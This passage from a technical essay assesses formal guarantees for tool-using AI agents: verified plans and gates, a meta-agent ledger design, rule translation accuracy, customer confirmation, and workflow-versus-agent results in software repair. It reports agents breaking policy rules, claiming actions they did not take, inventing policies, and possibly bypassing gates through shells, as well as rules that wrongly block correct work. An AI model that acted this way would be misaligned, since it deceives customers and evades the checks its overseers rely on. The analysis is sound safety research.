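| Retail | $0.370 | $0.640 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.972 | $0.431 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

Planning adds more overhead in conversations because the model writes a new plan after every customer message. With Opus on the airline tasks, planning added a median of 2.7 seconds per turn, and 7.8 seconds or more in the slowest 1% of turns. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, which reduces wasted steps.

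### How much the proof contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed, then the share completed without a violation, with the total number of violations in brackets:

| Design | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified plan | 54% → 44% (13) | 58% → 32% (27) |
| Verified plan | 56% → 46% (10) | 56% → 32% (24) |
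| Verified plan with sub-plans | 54% → 50% (12) | 62% → 38% (22) |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and gate | 60% → 60% (0) | 62% → 62% (0) |

Verification alone made very little difference, adding one clean success for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The agents still committed 12 and 22 violations, respectively, because they could depart from verified plans and some plans were only partly verified. Adding the gate removed every violation and produced five more clean successes for GPT-5.4-mini and 12 for Gemini.

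This is good evidence for the gate, and it shows that a gate need not reduce task success as severely as in the customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues cite. But the experiment doesn't show how much the gate depends on a verified plan, because He and colleagues didn't test it with an unverified plan or with no plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which checks calls without a plan and failed to prevent 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini. A developer who finds it impractical to write a new plan on every turn would want to know how Soteria's gate performs alone.

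### What 100% conformance means

The gate refuses calls based on the same formulas that define a violation, so 100% conformance to the safety rules is expected if the gate works. The result confirms that the gate worked as intended on these tasks, but not that the formulas match the airline's policy.

He and colleagues also changed the formulas during the evaluation. While auditing the results, they corrected some that misstated the policy and added others that were missing. An airline should do the same, but the 100% describes the final formulas on the tasks that helped to correct them. A stronger test would fix the formulas first and then have people who know the policy look for violations in new conversations.

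Some of the published airline formulas are looser than the policy, so an agent could break the policy and still score 100%. Insurance should permit a cancellation only if it covers the customer's reason, but the formula requires only that the customer has insurance. Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases. No formula stops an agent from upgrading a booking to business class in order to cancel it, though He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit this.

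Other formulas are stricter than they need to be. One formula prevents an agent that has looked up a booking from transferring the customer to a human until it has run a flown check, whatever the customer wanted. A Toolathlon formula meant to protect data files blocks any terminal command that contains both the letters "rm" (the command for deleting files) and an extension such as ".csv". Taken literally, it would block a search for the word "format" in a CSV file, but it would still allow a Python command that deletes the file with "os.remove".

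The task success rates provide a partial check on these problems, because τ²-bench's scoring doesn't use the formulas. If the formula wrongly allowed a cancellation, the task would usually fail. With Opus, Soteria reached the expected outcome in 88% of the airline tasks, so such mistakes can't have been very common there, except where the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

### How often unguarded agents break rules

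Estimates of how often unguarded agents break rules vary widely, largely because researchers count different things:

| Source | What counts as a violation | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues, airline | A call that breaks one of 24 formulas | 18–42% of tasks |
| He and colleagues, retail | A call that breaks one of 33 formulas | 10–14% of tasks |
| He and colleagues, Toolathlon | A call that breaks one of 41 formulas | 44–58% of tasks |
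| Zhang and colleagues, airline | A forbidden change to the database | 3–24% of conversations |
| *Beyond Task Completion*, airline and retail | A wrong action or statement, or a failure to respect the customer's wishes or answer a question | 27–78% of successful runs |

He and colleagues count a missing check as a violation even if the action was harmless. For example, an agent could correctly work out from the dates that a customer hasn't flown yet and cancel a booking that qualifies, but it would still violate the formula if it never called the check for whether the customer had flown.

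*Beyond Task Completion* used GPT-5 to judge three models, including GPT-5 itself, on τ-bench. A success counted as corrupt if, for example, the agent invented a policy or claimed to have done something it hadn't. By this standard, no model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly in all four attempts. No gate on tool calls would catch a false statement about a refund policy, which can seriously mislead a customer.

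Some violations hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to look for breaches. It extracted 68 rules about what the airline's agent may say and 36 about the order of its steps. In one conversation, the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked and received full marks on τ²-bench. The tool flagged the agent for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense, for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. Only the missing lookup could plausibly have hidden a failed cancellation.

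An airline therefore can't use any of these percentages as an estimate of harm.

### Agentic Redux: checking the next state

Soteria checks what one agent plans to do. When several agents share a task, their combined actions can cause a violation even if each agent follows its own rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone is within budget, but if both agents act on the original balance, they overspend by $5,000, an error that database engineers call write skew.

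Sterling encountered a similar problem with medical billing in Arizona, where the number of drug tests the state's health programme covers depends on how long a patient has been abstinent. After 90 days, a patient is eligible for three detailed tests in a 90-day period. After a relapse, the limit is one every seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient has a detailed test on 23 March, and a simpler test finds opioids on 26 March. The clinic orders another detailed test the same day to confirm the result. This test isn't covered, because the relapse has changed the limit and the last detailed test was only three days earlier, but it would look covered to a billing agent with the old abstinence record.

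Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, gives all final decisions to one program. Each agent sees only the part of the shared record that its role needs, and it can propose a change but can't make one. The program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, is ordinary code. It handles one proposal at a time:

1. It calculates what the whole record would look like after the change.
2. It checks every rule against that new record.
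3. If all the rules pass, it makes the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or sends it to a human, depending on which rule failed.
4. It adds one entry to a ledger that nobody can edit through the system.

The roles and rules come from an ontology, which here covers more than the lists used in older dialogue systems. A human expert describes the things in the domain, what can happen to them, and the policies that apply. A language model then groups processes that use similar data into roles, extracts rules from the policies and from the conditions each process requires, and turns all this into code. Sterling leaves the description to the expert because language models are worse than experts at creating ontologies, although they are good at reasoning with existing ones.

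### What Sterling's theorems cover

Sterling models the design in the typed lambda calculus, a small formal language for reasoning about programs. Everything unpredictable, including the models' outputs, tool results and the order in which agents act, becomes a sequence ω that the program reads from outside. If I is the set of rules and s₀ is the initial record, the main theorem is:

If s₀ satisfies I, then for every ω, every record the system can reach satisfies I.

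The proof is by induction, like the one for the cancellation flow. The first record satisfies the rules by assumption. Only an approval can change the record, and the meta-agent approves a change only after checking the resulting record. The theorem therefore holds even if every agent is malicious or controlled by a prompt injection.

To qualify, a domain must supply four things:

- a finite set of data fields, each with a type
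- a set of actions that agents can propose
- a list of rules, each of which a program can judge from a single state of the record
- a function that calculates the next record from the current one, the action and the time, without side effects.

The definition is broad. The airline's rule qualifies if the record stores the result of each flown check, since the rule can then be "every cancelled booking has a clear check". A rule requiring a clear explanation of a fee qualifies only if something else first turns the explanation into a recorded value. A domain with no rules also qualifies, though the theorem is then true but useless.

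Sterling recommends the design for a narrower group of domains, where agents could cause write skew and auditors need to see every decision in order. If the work always passes from one agent to the next, a simpler pipeline may be enough.

The theorem applies to the record, which can differ from what actually happened. If the airline's booking system fails to carry out a cancellation, the record can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Sterling leaves accurate recording of outside events to the surrounding software. The theorem also covers only safety properties, and Sterling leaves liveness to a later paper.

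A second theorem shows that every decision adds exactly one entry to the ledger and that no later step changes or removes it. An approval entry records the action and the time, and a refusal entry also identifies the first rule that failed. Like any log of actions, the ledger doesn't show why an agent made a proposal. The theorem also doesn't rule out an administrator editing the stored file outside the system.

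Both of Sterling's worked examples include a human who handles difficult cases, such as a doctor deciding how to respond to a relapse. All other decisions wait until this person has answered. The person may override the rules by approving a record that breaks them, so the main theorem holds only if every human decision satisfies the rules. The ledger lists the rules that an override broke. An override could also block later changes, because the meta-agent checks every rule against every later record and can't approve any change that leaves the violation in place.

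Sterling provides working code for the billing example and for a system that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. A language model wrote about 90% of the proof appendix. Sterling checked the proofs and caught errors in earlier versions. The main argument is short enough for readers to check themselves.

There is much less evidence of practical performance. Sterling has derived agents from ontologies in seven domains, using three architectures, and calls this a small sample. The paper doesn't measure how many tasks the agents complete, how often the meta-agent refuses a correct proposal, or how long an expert needs to write the ontology.

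## What a guarantee assumes

Sterling's theorem has the same form as the proofs for task flows, gates and verified plans. It shows that if certain conditions hold, no run breaks the rules. For an airline's agent, there are five main conditions:

1. The rules match what the people behind the policy meant.
2. The system turns the customer's words into the right task state.
3. The tools behave as their descriptions promise.
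4. Every consequential action passes through the gate.
5. The harm is an action that the rules can name.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) states its assumptions unusually clearly. It describes a gate that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and it proves that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. The paper concludes that the agent cannot make a forbidden change if the gate sees the true state of the system and every consequential call goes through it, but that the guarantee is only as good as the rules people reviewed.

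If p₁ to p₅ are the chances that each condition fails in a given conversation, a perfect proof gives the airline this bound:

P(harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

The bound holds even if the failures are related. If each of the five conditions fails in 1% of conversations, the bound is 5%, and a stronger proof would not lower it.

### Rules that miss the meaning

A policy can be unclear before anyone translates it. Cao found 17 gaps in the airline and retail policies from the text alone. One clause lets the agent offer compensation after "changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents read this as requiring a change or cancellation first and withheld the compensation, but the benchmark's answer requires neither. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts.

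A formal rule can express only one reading, so a translator who doesn't notice the gap will decide the airline's policy by accident. Cao proposes auditing each clause first, by asking whether it covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on anything unstated. One clarifying sentence can then settle every affected case. The maintainers of τ³-bench edited individual tasks instead, and two of the tasks ended up with opposite answers on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight.

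Translation then adds its own errors. Dantas and colleagues consider this step the bottleneck for the whole field. Their survey of 38 studies cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o, now an old model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Almost all of its output was valid, but only about a quarter had the right meaning. The best model with extra training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Dantas and colleagues give this evidence their lowest certainty rating, partly because it comes from one benchmark.

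*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) found a similar gap for temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time. Its specialised system did better than three general models from 2024, the best of which got the meaning right 15.4% of the time. More recent general models seem much stronger. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts but kept failing on some, and human ratings of difficulty didn't always predict which.

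The newest and most encouraging measurement comes from *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026). The study translated 714 sentences about who may do what in health-record, course-registration and conference systems into access rules. The model only fills in a template with the person, action, resource and any condition, and ordinary code turns the template into rules.

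| Source | Material | Valid form | Right meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dantas and colleagues, citing a test of GPT-4o | Planning problems | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Rules about order and time | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Habib and colleagues | Access rules | 100% | 95.7% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. In the first two, a translation counts as correct only if it is logically equivalent to a reference answer. Habib and colleagues instead judged whether each output meant the same as the original sentence, since there is often more than one correct way to write a rule. They marked the outputs themselves, with help from a language model, but without seeing which system had produced each one. Only 44.5% of the outputs matched the reference rules exactly.

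They also accepted outputs with minor problems, and 77.0% had no problem. A minor problem could be a name that is too general, which may matter a great deal in an access rule. If a sentence lets someone see a patient's medical identifier but the rule names the patient's whole record, that person can read everything in the record.

If 95.7% of sentences are correct and errors are independent, a policy of 50 sentences has only about an 11% chance of containing no errors (0.957^50).

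### Finding the wrong rules

Habib and colleagues' best remedy is to translate each rule back into plain English and have a separate model call judge whether the original sentence states it. Together with a few simple checks, this sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. If the person corrected all 26, the chance of an error-free 50-sentence policy would rise to about 70%. Checking only a rule's structure is much less effective. In an earlier test, it caught 9.2% of 120 deliberate errors.

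A logic solver can miss even a reversed comparison. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), replacing "greater than" with "less than" does not change the solver's verdict, because both versions can be satisfied.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate the formal version back into English, then turn that English into logic again. A program checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this on Texas transport and wildlife law. Agreement is useful evidence that the formal version is faithful to the original text, but a model could make the same mistake in both translations into logic.

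*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives a sentence's possible readings from a grammar of English, so it does not rely on a second translation. It certifies a translation only if the translation is equivalent to one of those readings, and abstains if the check is inconclusive. If the sentence is ambiguous, *FOL-Proof* could still certify a translation that matches a reading the writer did not intend.

Some faulty rules stop the agent from working at all. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract candidate rules from the airline and retail policies, and found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the tools needed for authentication. A program can find this kind of deadlock by comparing the rule with the list of tools.

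Checking that a rule is workable doesn't show that it means the right thing. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations in which the agent had succeeded, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. Replaying conversations takes little effort and works well for finding rules that are too strict, but it misses rules that are too loose because they refuse nothing.

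A high refusal rate can also be mistaken for success. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, applied translated rules to agents working with medical records. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as strong coverage of the policy, but rules that blocked every change would score 100%. The original tasks came without a safety policy, so a block doesn't show that the change would have hurt anyone.

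People still have to review the rules, and the right help makes them much more accurate. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, gave reviewers of cloud-computing policies a readable description of the requests each policy would allow. Accuracy on the hardest part of the review rose from 39% to 93%. An airline could similarly show its policy staff examples of cancellations that the gate would allow. The review would have to continue after launch, since He and colleagues were still correcting their formulas during their evaluation.

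### Misreading the customer

Suppose a system misreads 1% of a customer's messages and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one misreading in 20 turns is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

In the worst case, any of these misreadings leads the system to cancel the wrong booking. Now suppose the system shows the customer the route, date and refund before it cancels, and asks for a yes or no. A wrong cancellation then requires a second failure. Either the customer misses the mistake, or the system misreads "no" as "yes". If customers notice a share c of the mistakes and the system misreads 1% of their replies, the chance of a wrong cancellation is:

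0.18 × [(1 − c) + 0.01c]

| Design | Chance of a wrong cancellation |
| --- | --- |
| No confirmation | 18% |
| Confirmation, customers notice half of the mistakes | 9% |
| Confirmation, customers notice 90% | 2% |
| Confirmation, customers notice all of them | 0.2% |

The system still misreads customers at the same rate per turn, and the extra turn raises the chance of at least one misreading to 19%. Confirmation helps because it catches most misreadings before they lead to an irreversible action. Most of its value depends on the customer's attention, which is a good reason not to ask for confirmation of every minor detail.

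The worst case overstates the risk for most conversations. If only three of the 20 messages supply details that the cancellation uses, the risk is about 3% without confirmation and about 0.3% with it, assuming customers notice 90% of the mistakes.

But real errors are not independent. A system may misread the same phrase every time, as Zhang and colleagues' matcher did with reworded requests. If the confirmation repeats the customer's phrase, the customer will naturally say yes. The confirmation needs to show what the system is about to do, such as "cancel Boston to Austin on 4 May and refund $310".

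The agent also mustn't be able to invent or reuse the customer's agreement. Sankar and colleagues have the customer confirm on a trusted screen. Each confirmation covers one exact tool call and the current state of the record, and works only once. Of the 1,702 calls their gate stopped on τ²-bench, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed.

### When tools and records differ from the model

Suppose the airline's refund function issues a refund, but the connection fails before the agent receives the result. The agent gets an error and tries again, so the customer is refunded twice. A rule allowing one refund per booking won't prevent this if the gate counts only confirmed refunds. Sankar and colleagues' gate records each permitted call before running it, so a single-use operation can't run again while its outcome is unknown. A person or another program then has to check whether the refund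 went through.

The record can also go out of date. If the agent checks at 9:00 that a customer has not flown and the customer boards at 9:05, a cancellation at 9:10 still satisfies the formula, because it followed a check that passed. The best fix is for the gate to recheck the booking immediately before the cancellation.

The software that enforces the rules may be unable to apply all of them. Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into the Policy Machine, a standard enforcement program, and it gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. But it couldn't check conditions, such as whether course registration was still open, so 98 of the 715 permissions would have applied even when their conditions weren't met. The test didn't reveal this because its expected answers came from the same rules without their conditions. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving conditional permissions out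 of the Policy Machine and having the application check them.

The fourth condition fails if the agent can get around the gate through a shell or a browser. An airline can guard against this by giving only the gate, not the agent, credentials that can change bookings. The gate should also refuse any call whose effects it can't determine. In Sankar and colleagues' security tests, 13% of the stopped calls used tools whose effects the gate couldn't determine, including general shell commands.

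### Harm that no rule names

Formal rules usually cover only part of a policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote formal rules for the parts of the τ²-bench policies that a gate on tool calls can enforce. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 calls that these rules forbid, and with it they made none. Yet a language model that judged the conversations against the full policy still found a violation in 5.6% to 6.5% of those with the gate, compared with 9.7% of those without it. The judge makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but agents can violate the policy without making a forbidden call.

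Some harms involve no tool call. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

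*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) treats the ruling as a precedent that makes organisations liable for what their chatbots say. This overstates the ruling's legal force, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but an airline would be unwise to ignore the ruling. The paper also mentions New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised businesses to break housing and employment laws.

An action gate would have allowed both chatbots to give this advice, because they only produced text. Mondl and colleagues say that their rules can block tool calls but not harmful dialogue, and Yu and colleagues leave rules about speech out of scope.

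The most reliable fix is to use approved text for statements that customers will rely on. The agent could call a function that displays the airline's bereavement policy, so the gate could check and log the call. The model could still choose the wrong passage, or contradict it in the next sentence. Preventing such contradictions would mean giving up free text on the topic, as in older systems with pre-written replies. The airline could also promise to honour whatever its chatbot tells customers, which would make the airline pay for mistakes but not prevent them.

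A few researchers are trying to verify conversations themselves. In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) used annotated conversations to build a model of therapy sessions that includes the phase of the session, the kind of thing each person says, and an estimate of the patient's mood. They simulated many sessions to estimate how often a requirement would hold. When the therapist always chose the kind of reply expected to improve the patient's mood most, 20% to 29% of sessions ended in a sufficiently positive state. When replies followed the usual pattern in the data, 10% to 19% did.

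This estimate is for a simplified model and doesn't guarantee what a chatbot would say. Dettori and colleagues also acknowledge that improving the patient's mood may not be a therapist's only goal.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A sequence of actions can produce a result nobody wanted even if the rules allow each action. The airline's policy forbids changing the destination of a booking, but it has no rule on whether the agent may cancel the booking and make a new one. Cao found that some agents did this and others refused. Similarly, a list of patients and a list of appointment times may each be harmless, but together they could reveal who is seeing which specialist.

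A developer can write a rule against a sequence only after thinking of it. Spera (2026), in *Safety as Computation*, instead calculates everything that a set of capabilities can lead to. The method needs a list of rules of the form "if all the capabilities in S are available, the capabilities in T become available". Starting from a set A, a program adds the results of every rule whose requirements are met, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of A, written cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when:

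cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

This is fast even for large sets, because the program doesn't have to try every possible sequence.

One example uses hotel bookings from MultiWOZ. Booking a room requires a list of matching hotels, a hotel name, a day, the number of people and the length of stay. Suppose booking is forbidden. A system with only the first three can't book, and neither can a system with only the last two, but a system with all five can. Two sets of capabilities can therefore each be safe alone but unsafe together, so approving an agent's tools one by one isn't enough.

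Spera's guarantee assumes that the system has identified every capability involved (completeness) and that capabilities, once gained, are not lost. If a capability is revoked, the program has to recalculate the closure.

Completeness is the harder assumption to meet. Spera's data include human annotations of what each customer asked for, so nothing is missing. To test the assumption, Spera leaves out some slots and predicts that safety violations will stay below 1% as long as the system picks up more than 90% of slots. Even if this holds, the system offers a low failure rate rather than a guarantee. Rules can be missing too, because the program that learned them kept a rule only if its result followed at least 75% of the time. That threshold suits Spera's main goal of preparing answers to likely follow-up questions, but it would leave out a route to a forbidden outcome that works half the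 time.

An airline whose agent has a dozen well-understood functions could write the rules by hand and find combinations such as upgrading a booking in order to cancel it, but it could not do this for an agent with shell access.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

These assumptions are also at the centre of a wider dispute about AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees built from three parts:

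- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of a violation:

P(violation, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Soteria has a small version of each part. The tool contracts are its world model, the formulas are its specification, and Dafny is its verifier.

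Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols and that the physical world is too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. To prove that a treatment can't harm a patient, for example, someone would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of that patient. The social world is no easier to model, since nobody has a formula that predicts what a grieving customer will do after reading a chatbot's answer.

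One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include possibilities that could never occur, as long as it leaves out none that matter. Dafny does this with the age of a booking. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to represent uncertainty explicitly. But a very cautious model will rule out many useful actions.

A second reply is that a guarantee can be narrow. An airline doesn't need to predict a customer's behaviour to prove that every cancellation comes after a check. The system can also stop when something happens that is impossible under its model, as Soteria does when a tool breaks its contract.

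I think these replies work against the claim that useful guarantees are impossible, but they don't remove Dickson's main problem. If δ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the real limit is roughly:

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ

The verifier can make ε very small, but it can't calculate δ. People have to estimate δ from tests and experience, so the limits of testing still apply. A harm that nobody thought to include in the model adds nothing to ε, however likely it is.

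The evidence from narrow digital tasks favours Dalrymple and colleagues. Sankar and colleagues' gate and Soteria both eliminated the violations their rules defined, across a range of models. Dickson's two requirements are unusually easy to meet in these tasks. People designed the booking database, so its structure is known, and a program can read its current state directly. The database also contains nearly everything relevant to a rule about whether a booking is cancelled.

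That advantage is limited to what the database records. Whether the customer meant this booking, whether they understood the fee, and whether the policy was fair are facts about people that the database doesn't contain. The misreadings, ambiguous clauses and false promises above are good evidence for Dickson's side of the argument, even in airline customer service.

Tests with robots and cars add little to the case so far. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec eliminated hazardous actions by household agents and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving. But these tests ran in simulators, where a program can again read the true state of the world. A real car has to infer that state from its sensors, and a proof about its decisions would depend on how often those inferences are wrong.

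## What restriction costs in capability and labour

A guarantee can hold perfectly and still not be worth its price. An airline that restricts its agent can pay in four ways:

- **Missing requests:** a customer wants something the structure has no place for, such as finding out whether moving the date would be cheaper than cancelling.
- **Over-blocking:** the structure covers the request, but a faulty rule or task state stops a correct action.
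- **Labour:** people have to write the tasks, flows and rules, and revise them when the policy or the tools change.
- **Computation:** the system makes extra model calls to plan, check or retry.

Researchers know much more about some effects of restriction than others. They can measure over-blocking whenever they know the right answer, as Zhang and colleagues did when they traced 35 missing steps to a wrong task state. Benchmarks rarely show which requests a restricted agent can't handle, because designers usually write tasks that the available tools can complete. Restriction can increase or reduce computation. Soteria more than doubled the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6, but more than halved the cost of a Toolathlon task. A strict output format can lower accuracy, and the usual remedy, a second model call, adds computation.

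### The hours behind a flow

Firms rarely publish what their flows and rules cost to write and maintain. The most useful figure comes from research by He and colleagues, who needed a few hours per domain to turn an existing policy into formulas. That doesn't include writing the policy or years of upkeep. *Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hand-built pipelines around coding models as costly to build and maintain, and notes that developers often have to retune the prompts and tools for each new benchmark.

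The labour cost of a flow matters more when customers rarely make the request it handles. Suppose a flow takes 200 hours to write and 20 hours a month to maintain, at $100 an hour. It costs $44,000 in its first year. That is about 4 cents per conversation if spread over a million conversations, but $8.80 if spread over 5,000, which may be more than each conversation is worth. Developers therefore leave out rare requests, so labour cost is a major reason that some requests have no flow.

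A program could write the workflows instead. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model generate workflows for sample questions and revise those that fail. Successful workflows go into a pool, and a second component learns which workflow suits which kind of question. With GPT-4o-mini, the system averaged 81.4% on four maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for the model alone and 78.8% for an earlier method that searches for one workflow per benchmark.

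This saves the work of writing task flows, but it also removes their main benefit, which is that somebody read them before they ran. The search keeps whatever produces right answers, so a cancellation workflow that skipped checking whether the customer had already flown could survive if none of the sample customers had. The method also allows a developer to fill the pool with workflows that people have reviewed instead. If every workflow in the pool satisfied a rule, the rule would hold whichever one the system picked, but somebody would have to do the reviewing.

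### Software repair from 2024 to 2026

Software repair has the best record of how much capability is lost to restriction as models improve, because researchers have tried both fixed workflows and open-ended agents on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. The system gets a report or request along with the code, and must write a patch that passes hidden tests.

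Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether this job needed an agent at all. Their system always takes the same three steps:

1. **Locate:** the model looks at a tree of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, then narrows these down to functions and finally to places to edit.
2. **Repair:** the model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. **Validate:** the model writes a test that reproduces the bug. Ordinary code runs this test and the project's existing ones on every patch, then submits the most common patch among those that do best.

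In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next. With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32%), at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. No open-source agent did better at the time. SWE-agent, one of the best known, fixed 23% at $1.62 per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best commercial system, which was closed-source, fixed 43%.

Xia and colleagues plausibly explained the result by noting that an agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue and that the models of 2024 were bad at noticing their own mistakes, so one wrong step could spoil all the later ones. OpenAI adopted Agentless to present the coding abilities of GPT-4o and o1.

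Better models then did better in the same kind of workflow. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people had confirmed were solvable. In an Agentless-style workflow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 50.8% of the issues and the paper's own model fixed 60.4%, the highest for any workflow. After some extra training, the same model fixed 48.6% when run as an agent.

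The workflow's 12-point lead came from extra computation. It had chosen among 40 patches using 40 tests, while the agent had one attempt. With one patch and one test, the workflow scored 48.0%, about the same as the agent. Yang and colleagues also warn that fixed workflows struggle when a repair needs several rounds of small changes.

Dai and colleagues show what an agent gains from being able to continue. They compared Aider, which follows a fixed procedure, with their own deliberately simple agent on a set of programming exercises. The first two columns of results show the share of exercises solved within two rounds of tests, and the last shows how the agent did when it had 50 turns:

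| Model | Aider, two tests | Agent, two tests | Agent, 50 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 17.6% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.4% | 13.9% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.7% | 38.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% |

The fixed procedure prevented early mistakes, while the agent recovered from them. The ability to recover helped GPT-4o-mini little and the Claude models a great deal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Aider never got 50 turns, and a workflow that repeated its repair step might have narrowed the gap. But *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that agents also dominated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and could handle complex issues that fixed pipelines could not.

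By September 2026, the top scores on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard were close to 100%. The leaderboard mostly uses a minimal agent whose only tool is a shell. Claude Opus 5 fixed 97.0% of the issues at $1.29 each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 96.4% at $0.10. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have saturated. More elaborate software around the model didn't improve accuracy for GPT-5.5, which fixed 82.6% of the issues with the minimal agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, although Codex cost about half as much.

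The exact scores may be unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or solutions in training. It recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

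Contamination would raise a workflow's score as well as an agent's, so it affects the level of the scores more than the difference between them. A more serious limitation is that Vals AI ran no fixed workflow, so its results don't show how Claude Opus 5 would do inside Agentless. It might do very well, but the agent scores 97%, so a workflow could beat it by at most three percentage points.

Researchers in this field still use fixed workflows. *TDFlow* (2025) does not let the model choose its next step. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless, which lets its developers focus training on writing the patch. Yang and colleagues similarly use the workflow to teach skills that the model later applies as an agent.

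The winning agent's only tool is a shell, which is awkward for safety because a permission list limits a shell less than any other kind of tool. When Vals AI evaluates the agent, it imposes limits from outside by running the agent in an isolated container and requiring its patch to pass tests.

### Work that nobody listed in advance

Xia and colleagues could write a workflow for software repair because it is one recognisable kind of task, but much paid work is not. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

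An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Anyone writing a specification for these projects would have the same problem.

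In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed 41.3% for the new model at high effort, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 successes to about 99 in 13 months.

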